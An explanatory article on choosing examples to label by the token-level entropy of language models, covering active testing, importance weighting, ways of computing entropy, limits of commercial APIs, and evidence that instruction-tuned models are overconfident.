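# Overconfident language models and token-level entropy as a guide to which examples to label

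## Choosing which examples to label from a model's uncertainty

In machine learning, a label is the correct answer that a person attaches to an example, such as a diagnosis for a scan or a topic for a news story. Examples are often plentiful but labels are expensive, so researchers have long looked for ways to label only the examples that matter most. One of the most common methods uses the model's own uncertainty to choose them. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 medical questions and no answer key. A language model, which generates text by predicting which piece of text comes next, has answered all of them, but the one physician who can check the answers has time for only 100.

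The 10,000 questions form the pool, and the 100 that the physician can check are the label budget. A rule called the acquisition function gives each question in the pool an acquisition score, which determines how likely the question is to be sent to the physician. Here the score is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned while answering. A question scores high if the model spread its probability over several competing answers instead of putting nearly all of it on one.

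*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case: medical prior authorization, the procedure that determines whether an insurer will cover a treatment. It often relies on long clinical questionnaires, which are in effect a series of multiple-choice questions about a patient, and only clinicians can label the correct answers reliably. Clinicians have limited time for labeling, and the labels they do produce go to training first, which leaves few for evaluation.

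### Labels for training and labels for testing

The physician's 100 verdicts can be used to train a model or to evaluate one. In active learning, developers choose which examples to label so that a model trained on them improves as fast as possible. In active testing, the model stays fixed, and evaluators choose the examples so that 100 labels give the most precise estimate of its average error over all 10,000.

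Random choice is the standard of comparison for selecting both training and test examples. In testing, estimates from random samples average out to the true figure over many repetitions, but in practice the test is run only once. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, an estimate from 100 random questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so two hospitals that follow the same protocol could easily report 76% and 84% for the same model. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), which gave the task its name, aims to reduce this scatter while keeping the estimate correct on average. Labeling a question that the model almost certainly answers correctly does little to reduce uncertainty about the average, so labels are most useful where errors are likely or large.

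A label is valuable for training if it improves the model. This criterion and the one for testing favour different examples when experts disagree. If half of all physicians would answer a question one way and half the other, a single verdict is close to a coin toss, and a model can learn almost nothing from it. Popular active-learning methods therefore avoid this noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and look for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. An evaluator cannot skip the disputed questions, because the answer key will contradict the model on about half of them, and those errors count toward the average as much as any others. Kossen and colleagues give this as one reason why scores built for active learning do not simply carry over to testing. Plain entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so on this point alone it suits testing better than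 training.

### Taking the top of the list or drawing lots

Once every question has a score, the simplest procedure is to take the 100 highest. In active learning, this usually happens in rounds. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the current model scores the pool, annotators label the chosen examples, and developers move those examples into the training set and update the model. The updated model then scores the remaining examples, and the loop continues until the budget runs out or the model no longer improves.

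The alternative is to draw questions at random, with each question's chance proportional to its score. A question with a score of 0.6 is then three times as likely to be drawn next as one with a score of 0.2.

Checking only the most uncertain answers is a poor way to estimate a model's error rate. Suppose the physician checks the 100 most uncertain answers in a pool of 10,000 and finds 45 wrong. That 45% error rate applies to the most uncertain 1% of the pool and reveals little about the other 9,900 questions. Kossen and colleagues warn that selecting the least certain points will tend to overestimate the error, and that the distortion is stronger for overconfident models. The estimate can't be corrected afterward, because most of the pool had no chance of being selected. A lottery gives every question some known chance of selection, so evaluators can correct the skew by giving each question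 an importance weight. A question four times as likely to be drawn as the average one counts for roughly a quarter as much.

The correction works only if every question has a nonzero chance of being chosen. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give two ways to turn a ranking into selection probabilities that meet this condition. One passes the scores through a softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one. The other picks a question uniformly at random with a small probability and otherwise takes the top-ranked question. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use a method similar to the second, mixing a small uniform probability into probabilities proportional to the scores.

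An acquisition score for testing is a guess at the model's loss on each question, meaning the numerical penalty for its answer, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ideally, evaluators would draw questions with probability exactly proportional to their loss, then give the questions more likely to be drawn proportionally less weight. The larger losses and smaller weights would cancel, so a single label would give the pool's average loss exactly. Evaluators can't do this because the losses depend on labels they don't have yet. The closer the score's guess is to the true loss, the less the estimated average varies from sample to sample.

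The case for correcting the skew is weaker in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction can help simple models such as linear regression, in which each example shifts the whole fitted function. For deep neural networks it was often useless or harmful, because the skew towards hard examples partly offsets their tendency to overfit. This helps explain why labelling the highest-ranked examples is still normal in active learning, while active testing needs a lottery or another design in which each example's chance of selection is known.

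### Probabilities, entropy and calibration

At each step, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the hospital's questions are multiple-choice and the model has to reply with a letter, its probabilities for A, B, C and D show how strongly it favors one answer. A reply in sentences has a separate set of probabilities for each token position, so getting a single score requires choosing how to combine them.

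Entropy condenses a set of probabilities into a single number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th outcome and the logarithm is natural. With two possible answers, a 50/50 split gives an entropy of 0.69, the highest value possible for two outcomes. A 90/10 split gives 0.33, and a 99/1 split gives 0.06. Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct, so a question where the model puts 99% on a dangerous dose gets the same 0.06 as one where it puts 99% on the safe dose. Selection by entropy therefore tends to miss confident errors, which are wrong answers with high probability and thus low entropy.

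How often that happens depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. An overconfident model gives probabilities that are higher than its accuracy. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator groups answers of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 6,000 answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other 4,000 have 70% and 65%, the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points. A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence scores are useful for choosing examples. A model that gives every answer 80% and is right on 80% of them has an ECE of zero, but its confidence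 doesn't help pick 100 questions to label out of 10,000.

Different versions of a language model can assign different probabilities to the same text. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions, which produces an instruction-tuned model like those behind chat assistants. All training after the first stage is called post-training.

In active testing, the model that computes the score can be different from the target model, whose error the hospital wants to know. A surrogate model, often one that is cheaper to run, can supply the uncertainty that guides the choice of examples. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a surrogate with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to choose test examples for a target with 70 billion. The hospital could likewise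 run the small model on all 10,000 questions and the large one on only the 100 that the physician will check.

### From news titles to language models

The practice is older than language models of this kind. David Lewis and William Gale at AT&T Bell Laboratories named it uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). They wanted classifiers that could recognise newswire stories on a given subject from the title alone. Their subjects were rare, and the most common of the ten made up about 0.5% of titles. Random labelling works badly for rare subjects, because if one text in a thousand belongs to a category, 500 random texts will usually contain none from it. Lewis and Gale started each classifier from three titles on the subject. In each of 249 rounds, they labelled four more titles, the two whose estimated probability of being on the subject was just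 above 0.5 and the two just below. With two outcomes, entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5.

In most categories, fewer than 1,000 titles chosen this way did as well as 100,000 or more chosen at random, and in some cases selection cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 500. The larger ratios should be discounted somewhat, as the two researchers pointed out. For six of the ten categories, a classifier trained on 999 selected titles beat one trained on all 319,463, which means that their training procedure made poor use of large samples. They also warned, correctly, that a single classifier tends to underestimate its uncertainty, and that measuring a classifier's quality from a non-random sample of labels would require new methods. Active testing later took up the second problem.

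By 2008 researchers were applying the method to sequence labelling, where a model labels every word in a sentence, for instance to mark names of people or proteins. Annotators label whole sentences, so researchers had to combine the uncertainties about individual words into one score per sentence. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, compared fifteen scores on eight collections of text. One was token entropy, which they defined as the entropy of the label probabilities at each word, averaged over the sentence. Another was sequence entropy, computed over complete labellings of the sentence. They measured performance on a scale up to 150, where faster improvement over 150 selected examples gives a higher value. Sequence entropy averaged 91.4, random choice 83.1 and token entropy 78.0.

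Token entropy, a popular uncertainty score, did worse than random choice, but much of the gap comes from one collection of newswire articles, where token entropy scored 38.9 and random choice 78.8. On the other seven collections, the two were level on average. Settles and Craven found that averaging entropy over a sentence's length sometimes favoured short sentences with few or no names to label. When they summed the entropies instead, the mean score across all eight collections rose to 90.7. Both versions used the same uncertainty estimates for each word, so the improvement came from how they were combined.

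Uncertainty sampling has stayed the default since then, though mostly with small models. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 labelling projects with human annotators from 2020 onwards. Uncertainty sampling was the most common strategy, and most projects paired it with compact models such as BERT. Only two used a model with a billion parameters or more. The sample is small and leans towards Europe and people who had published on active learning, but it suggests that most practical experience with uncertainty sampling comes from small models and offers little direct evidence about the probabilities of large instruction-tuned ones.

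### Why entropy looked like the natural choice

Convenience accounts for part of entropy's appeal. The probabilities are a by-product of generating the answer, and the formula needs no labels and no extra training. Theory gave it a second justification. A common loss for models that output probabilities is the logarithmic loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Since the correct answer is unknown, Kossen and colleagues take the average of this loss over the surrogate's probabilities:

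$$a(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ stands for the surrogate's probabilities, $f$ for the target's, and $y$ runs over the possible answers to question $x$. The score is high where the surrogate assigns high probability to answers that the target assigns low probability. If one model serves as both, $\pi$ and $f$ are the same and the expression becomes the entropy formula. Kossen and colleagues advised against this shortcut unless computing power is scarce and there is reason to think that the model's uncertainties track its true loss, because the surrogate's predictions then never differ from the target's. To avoid running a large target model on the whole pool, Berrada and colleagues replaced the target's probabilities with the surrogate's, which reduced the formula to the surrogate's entropy.

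Entropy equals the expected logarithmic loss only if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If a model assigns 99% to one answer and 1% to another, on questions where its preferred answer is right 80% of the time, the entropy is 0.056 nats but the average logarithmic loss is 0.93 nats, more than sixteen times as large.

Berrada and colleagues worked on classification tasks with short, fixed sets of answers, where selecting examples by this score usually beat choosing them at random. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to free-text answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, the advantage disappeared. They suspected two faults in the score. Overconfident models concentrate their probability so heavily that the entropies of different questions fall in a narrow range near zero. A model can also spread probability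 over several wordings of one answer, which raises the question's entropy even though the meaning of the answer is settled.

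## Computing an entropy score from token probabilities

How much either fault distorts the ranking depends partly on how evaluators calculate the score. A model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so even a short written answer comes with hundreds of thousands of probabilities. Evaluators can reduce these to one score per question in several ways, which can rank the same pool differently.

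### From the first token to the whole answer

For multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter, only the first token matters. The evaluator reads off the probabilities of the options, divides them by their total so that they sum to one, and takes the entropy:

$$H_{\text{first}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p(a_k \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(a_j \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a_1$ to $a_K$ are the options, and $p(a_k \mid x)$ is the probability that the reply starts with option $a_k$. This score takes the least compute, since the model generates only one token per question. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (Chen, Ju and Qi, 2026) used a variant for sorting texts into categories, with the 50 most probable first tokens in place of a fixed list of options. Both versions miss a choice that comes later in the answer. "Heart attack" and "heart failure"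 start with the same word, so a model that splits its probability evenly between them can have a first-token entropy near zero.

For answers in sentences, a common score is token entropy averaged over the answer. The evaluator calculates the entropy of the full next-token distribution at each position $t$ and takes the mean over all $T$ tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

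The first sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens the model has already written. Suppose the model answers a question about a dose with three tokens: "5", "mg" and a full stop. At the first step it assigns a probability of 0.7 to "5", 0.2 to "10" and 0.1 to "20", so the entropy is 0.802 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At the second step it assigns 0.98 to "mg" and 0.02 to "ml", so the entropy is 0.098 nats. The full stop has a probability of 1 and an entropy of 0. The three entropies add up to 0.900 nats and average 0.300.

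The exponential of this average, here 1.35, is the branching factor. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it for outputs of $N$ tokens as

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

where $H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$ is the entropy over whole outputs. They picture text generation as a tree that splits at every token. A tree with 1.35 equally likely branches at each step has about 2.5 endings after three steps, which is the same uncertainty as in the dose answer. Instruction tuning pushes the branching factor towards 1, the value for a model with only one plausible next token.

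Sequence entropy treats each complete answer as a single outcome. Nobody can calculate it exactly for free text, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 already allow $10^{50}$ different strings. Evaluators instead sample $N$ answers and average their negative log-probabilities:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{seq}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y^{(n)} \mid x), \qquad \log p(y^{(n)} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \log p(y^{(n)}_t \mid x, y^{(n)}_{<t})$$

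This estimate needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. In the dose example, "5 mg." contributes 0.377 nats and the rarer "20 mg." contributes 2.32. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used this estimate as an acquisition score to choose prompts. GPT-4, standing in for a human annotator, then judged which of two answers to each prompt was better.

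If evaluators sample answers at random from the model, the sum of the $H_t$ equals, on average, the sequence entropy, as Yang and colleagues show with the chain rule for entropy. In the dose example both are 0.900 if the later steps are the same whichever number comes first. The equality no longer holds if the model always takes the most probable token, a common setting for reproducible answers, because the sum then leaves out the uncertainty along every other path.

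The last version divides each sampled answer's log-probability by its length before averaging:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_n} \log p(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated both sampling-based scores from ten samples per question and compared how well these scores, averaged token entropy and other measures predicted wrong answers.

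### What papers mean by "predictive entropy"

Papers sometimes use "predictive entropy" for different formulas. *HEPUKE* (Shang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps write analysis code for particle physics, calls the entropy at a single position "token-level predictive entropy" and then averages these values. *STAR* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a method for active learning with language models, calls the negative log-probability of the reference answer "predictive entropy". The hospital couldn't use the *STAR* score to choose questions for the physician, because calculating it requires the correct answer.

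| Quantity | Name in the paper |
|---|---|
| Full next-token entropy, averaged over the answer | "Token entropy" (Shi and colleagues); average of "token-level predictive entropy" (Shang and colleagues) |
| Full next-token entropy, summed over the answer | "Maximum entropy" (Zhang and colleagues); "realized entropy" (Yang and colleagues) |
| Mean negative log-probability of sampled answers | "Predictive entropy" (Muldrew and colleagues; Shi and colleagues) |
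| The same, divided by length | "Length-normalized predictive entropy" (Shi and colleagues) |
| Negative log-probability of the reference answer | "Predictive entropy" (Zhang and colleagues) |

Units also vary between papers. Chen and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits rather than nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The choice of unit doesn't change how questions rank, but a cutoff from one paper can be off by a factor of 1.44 in another.

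### Answer length

Suppose the model states the same dose in a polite sentence that adds ten tokens, each with a probability of 99.9% and a single alternative at 0.1%. Each added token has an entropy of 0.008 nats, so the sum rises from 0.900 to 0.979, while the mean falls from 0.300 to 0.075. The model is as uncertain about the dose as before, but a ranking by the mean could place this question below one with a short answer that the model is much less uncertain about.

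Two hundred such tokens would add 1.58 nats to a summed score, nearly twice the uncertainty of the original three-token answer. Summing therefore favours questions with long answers, whereas averaging favours those with short ones, as Settles and Craven found in sequence labelling.

Later tokens in a long answer tend to be more predictable than early ones. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a model writes, even after prompts made of random characters. Long answers therefore tend to get lower average entropy for reasons unrelated to the question's difficulty.

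A third option is to score only the tokens that carry the answer, such as the number in a dose. Shang and colleagues did something similar with a system that chooses an earlier analysis as an example for writing a new program, partly by how much it lowers the entropy of the generated code. They weighted the entropy of either all the code or only the module that selects particle collisions, while keeping a separate term for the code as a whole. Weighting the selection module gave programs with 65.0% of the physics accuracy that the best available choices would have reached, compared with 63.8% for weighting all the code. With 200 test programs, a gap this small could be chance. Scoring only the answer tokens also requires knowing where they are, which is easy in structured code and harder in an essay.

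### Chat templates and the first token

Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. A chat template adds these markers to a question. Without them, the model may continue the question instead of answering it, and the entropy then measures uncertainty about that continuation. Yang and colleagues used the official templates for all their instruction-tuned models.

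Even with the right template, the reply may not start with the answer. Suppose the model gives 97% to "The", as the start of "The correct answer is B", and the letters A to D share the other 3% in the proportions 4:3:2:1. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.28 nats. The maximum for four options is 1.39, so the model appears almost as uncertain as possible, although it might put 99% on B four words later. Evaluators can catch this by recording the letters' total probability before dividing. If it is low, they can tell the model to reply with a letter only, or write "The correct answer is" into the reply themselves and score the next token.

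The rest of the prompt also matters. Chen and colleagues found that putting the instructions after the worked examples, rather than before them, raised average accuracy on six classification datasets from 69.3% to 72.1%, but lowered it on one of them from 82.1% to 76.4%. They measured accuracy here, not entropy, but a change that alters so many answers must also alter the probabilities behind them. All questions in a pool should therefore have the same prompt format.

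### Temperature and truncation

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 make likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, the first step of the dose answer has an entropy of 0.590 nats instead of 0.802. Developers can also use temperature to correct overconfidence, but here evaluators only need to keep it fixed and report it.

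Temperature can also cause a mismatch, because some software reports the probabilities from before the temperature adjustment even though the model samples its answers from the adjusted ones. Averaging the unadjusted log-probabilities over first tokens sampled at temperature 0.7 gives 0.625 nats, which is not the entropy of either the adjusted or the unadjusted distribution.

Many systems also truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 90%, drops the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the dose answer, this removes "20" from the first step and lowers the entropy to 0.530. At the second step, only "mg" remains, so the entropy is zero.

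That zero is a serious problem for overconfident models. Every position where one token has at least 90% of the probability scores zero, whether that token has 91% or 99.99%. Many questions can then tie at zero, and a lottery with chances proportional to the scores would never draw them. Yang and colleagues calculate entropy after truncation at 0.9, which makes sense for studying the text a model produces. For an acquisition score, the full distribution at a temperature of 1 is better.

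### Why a few samples can give too low a score

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 100 rare answers. The sequence entropy is 0.102 nats, and 90% of it comes from the rare answers. An evaluator who samples ten answers has a 90% chance of getting the common one every time, which gives an estimate of 0.010 nats, a tenth of the true value. Otherwise, at least one rare answer turns up and the estimate is at least 0.93 nats.

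Yang and colleagues saw this kind of shortfall when they estimated the entropy of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The estimate rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. They say small samples systematically underestimate entropy because they miss the long tail of unlikely outputs. However, the average of sampled log-probabilities is correct in expectation, as a step in their proof implies. A typical estimate is too low, but a few very high ones make up the difference. The hospital calculates each score only once, so two questions with identical entropy could get scores of 0.010 and 0.93, and only the second would reach the physician.

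Using the full next-token distribution avoids much of this noise. If a single token determines the answer, as in the example with 100 rare answers, evaluators can compute the entropy at that position without sampling, and it is exactly 0.102. For longer answers, they still have to sample different token sequences, but at each step they can include the probabilities of the tokens that were not chosen.

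Storing the full distribution for every token of a long output takes a lot of memory. Yang and colleagues therefore use exact token entropies for short outputs and log-probabilities for long ones. They prove that, as an output gets longer, its negative log-probability per token converges to its average token entropy:

$$P\left(\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log p(y_{1:N} \mid x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right| < \epsilon\right) \to 1 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

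The proof relies on the surprises at different steps being uncorrelated, so that they partly cancel. The error per token shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the error in the total can still grow as $\sqrt{N}$, so the shortcut suits length-normalised scores better than sums. It also gives the entropy along only one particular answer, so a question that can lead to very different answers still needs several samples.

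Shang and colleagues used 5 samples, Shi and colleagues used 10, and Yang and colleagues used 50. With ten samples per question, the hospital would have to generate 100,000 answers to choose 100 of its 10,000 questions, whereas first-token entropy would require generating only one token per question.

### When the interface returns only the top 20

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the full distribution. Commercial interfaces return much less. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, gives a maximum of 20 alternatives per token. Shang and colleagues, who also worked from the top 20, put all the missing probability into one remainder term:

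$$m_t = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{20} p_{t,i}, \qquad H_{\text{tail}}(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_{t,i} \log p_{t,i} - m_t \log m_t$$

The alternative is to rescale the listed probabilities to sum to one, as Chen and colleagues do with their top 50 tokens. If an interface returned only the top two tokens for the first step of the dose answer, rescaling would give an entropy of 0.530 nats. Using the remainder term would give the correct value, 0.802 nats, because only one token is missing.

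If many tokens are missing, the remainder formula gives a lower bound because it treats them all as one token. The true entropy can be higher by at most $m_t$ times the logarithm of the number of missing tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, this maximum is about 0.01 nats when 0.1% of the probability is missing and about 0.59 nats when 5% is missing. Evaluators can use $m_t$ to check whether the list is long enough. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between using 50 tokens and the full vocabulary, but they worked on classification, where a few labels usually have nearly all the probability.

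Some of the strongest commercial models no longer return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. The reply was that Gemini 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

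For these models, evaluators can use an open-weight surrogate or sample several answers and count them. If seven of ten answers are "5 mg" and three are "10 mg", the entropy of the counts is 0.61 nats. Counting is a crude measure for confident models, because ten identical answers always give zero. Raising the temperature would produce more variety, but two of Google's newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature setting, according to the website of software developer Vincent Schmalbach, which cites Google's migration guide.

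### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, so evaluators have to decide which part to score. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then a one-letter answer, the answer contributes only one of the 2,001 token entropies in the average. The score then mostly measures how predictable the wording of the reasoning is.

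Scoring only the letter has a different flaw, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. Yang and colleagues point out that long reasoning moves the answer into the later part of the output, where entropy is low. Suppose the model reasons through a question ten times, answering B six times and C four times, and gives its chosen letter a probability of 99% each time. The entropy of the letter is 0.056 nats in every run, even though the answer varies between runs.

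To include that disagreement, evaluators can average the answer probabilities over several chains of reasoning $z_1$ to $z_N$ and then take the entropy of the average:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, z_n)$$

In this example, B averages 59.8% and C 40.2%, which gives an entropy of 0.674 nats, twelve times as high as in any single run. This requires generating ten full chains of reasoning per question. If the interface returns no log-probabilities, counting the final answers gives almost the same result here, 0.673 nats, because the model is nearly certain of its answer by the end of each chain.

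## Measuring how overconfident instruction-tuned models are, and why

Low entropy shows that a model has concentrated its probability on a few tokens. The model is overconfident only if it is right less often than those probabilities imply, and evaluators need an answer key to check that.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, lists three changes that can lower a model's entropy: making fewer errors of certain kinds, dropping redundant wording, and losing correct solutions the model used to find. The first is an improvement and the second is mostly harmless, so evaluators need to check accuracy as well before calling a drop in entropy a fault.

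### How much tuning concentrates probability

Yang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks from exam questions to news and story writing. The branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, was typically two to five times lower in the tuned models. At the start of an answer it was sometimes ten times lower, falling from 12 to 1.2, which is equivalent to a fall in entropy from 2.48 to 0.18 nats per token. Evaluators who score only the first token are therefore measuring the model where tuning has removed the most uncertainty.

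Tuning changed the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. However, Yang and colleagues used chat templates only for the tuned models, so their figures combine the effects of training and template. The gap between base and tuned models also depends on the task and the sampling settings. At a low temperature of 0.6, which hides much of the difference, the branching factor on science and mathematics questions from MMLU with step-by-step reasoning was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the tuned one.

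Yang and colleagues also tested whether a base model would become more predictable if it merely started its answers the way a tuned model does. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped. They concluded that base models already contain low-entropy ways of continuing, and that tuning mainly steers a model onto them with stock openings such as "Sure". But part of the drop may come from the procedure itself, because the small model took over where the large one was least certain.

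If this explanation is right, some of the concentration comes from style and has little to do with the answer. A tuned model that always opens with "Sure" has a lower average entropy than a base model with ten possible openings, even if both are equally unsure about the answer that follows. The branching factor can't separate certainty about style from certainty about the answer, so evidence of overconfidence has to come from tests with known answers.

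### Whether accuracy justifies the concentration

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the most direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU questions in three setups: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. This separates the effect of training from that of the template, which the branching-factor comparison did not do.

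The average ECE was 6.2 percentage points for the base models, 19.3 for the tuned models without the template and 22.0 with it. Accuracy also rose, from 68.1% to 71.8% and then 72.9%, so some of the extra confidence was justified, but confidence rose far more than accuracy. These ECE figures cover the probabilities of all four options, whereas many studies count only the model's chosen option, so the figures can't be compared directly with those from such studies.

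The effect of tuning on calibration varied widely between models. Tuning raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B by 2.2 points and that of Gemma 3 4B by 32.2. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase would be 9.3 points. In all three families, ECE rose less for the larger model than for the smaller one. A hospital therefore can't infer much about how overconfident its model is just from knowing that the model is instruction-tuned.

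Entropy, accuracy and calibration are more useful for choosing examples when they are measured on the same questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured all three for three pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) did the same for Pythia, a family of base models, and Dolly, a version of Pythia tuned to follow instructions. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the base model and the second for the tuned one. All the questions have four options, so the maximum entropy is 1.39 nats.

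| Models and test | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.60 → 0.18 | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.94 → 0.45 | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.84 → 0.63 | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| Pythia-7B → Dolly-7B, causal statements | 1.32 → 0.91 | 25.1 → 24.0 | 13.1 → 36.3 |
| Pythia-12B → Dolly-12B, causal statements | 1.32 → 0.53 | 23.1 → 21.2 | 14.9 → 56.4 |

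The Qwen and Mistral rows are the clearest evidence that tuning can concentrate a model's probability without improving its accuracy. Qwen lost about 70% of its entropy and answered no more questions correctly. Llama became more accurate, lost less entropy and stayed fairly well calibrated. Proskurina and colleagues also used two easier tests, on grade-school science and common sense. Entropy fell and ECE rose for every pair on both tests, though sometimes only slightly. On the science questions, for example, Llama's ECE rose from 8.0 to 8.5 points.

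The Pythia and Dolly figures need more caution. The models had to decide whether a sentence from a medical abstract described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. None of the four models could do the task, and always choosing the most common category would have been right about 42% of the time. Pythia's low ECE is weak evidence that its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because a model that guesses and spreads its probability almost evenly over four options will look roughly calibrated. The comparison does show that Dolly, which was built from the same weights, answered much more confidently without being any better at the task.

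### Base models can be overconfident too

In the same experiment, a model listed as "qwen-7b-base" gave most of its answers more than 95% confidence and was right on 32.8% of them. It is unclear whether this was a base model, because Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned despite its name. If it was a base model, the result would weaken the case that post-training causes overconfidence. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was well calibrated on MMLU, with an ECE of 4.4 points.

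Free-text questions provide better evidence. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models answer such questions, then calculated each answer's average token probability under the tuned model and under its base version. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the ECE was 17 to 34 points for the tuned models' probabilities and 3 to 11 for the base models' probabilities on the same answers. On three harder collections, the base models' probabilities were also far off, with an ECE of 16 to 32 points, but the tuned models' were worse, at 36 to 60.

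Some of this error comes from the measure. If the model writes a wrong name, most of the tokens around it may still be easy to predict, and they pull the average up. The measure was the same for both versions, though, so it can't explain the gap between them. Post-training makes calibration worse in nearly all of these comparisons, but a base model isn't necessarily a reliable reference, especially on questions that are hard for it.

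### Which training stage does the damage

Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Developers then often train it on people's preferences between responses, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, they can instead use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model whenever a program confirms that its answer is correct.

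Researchers first suspected RLHF of harming calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report included a calibration comparison, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the training stages in open models, found that instruction tuning clearly worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration, while three subsequent rounds of RLHF did no significant further harm.

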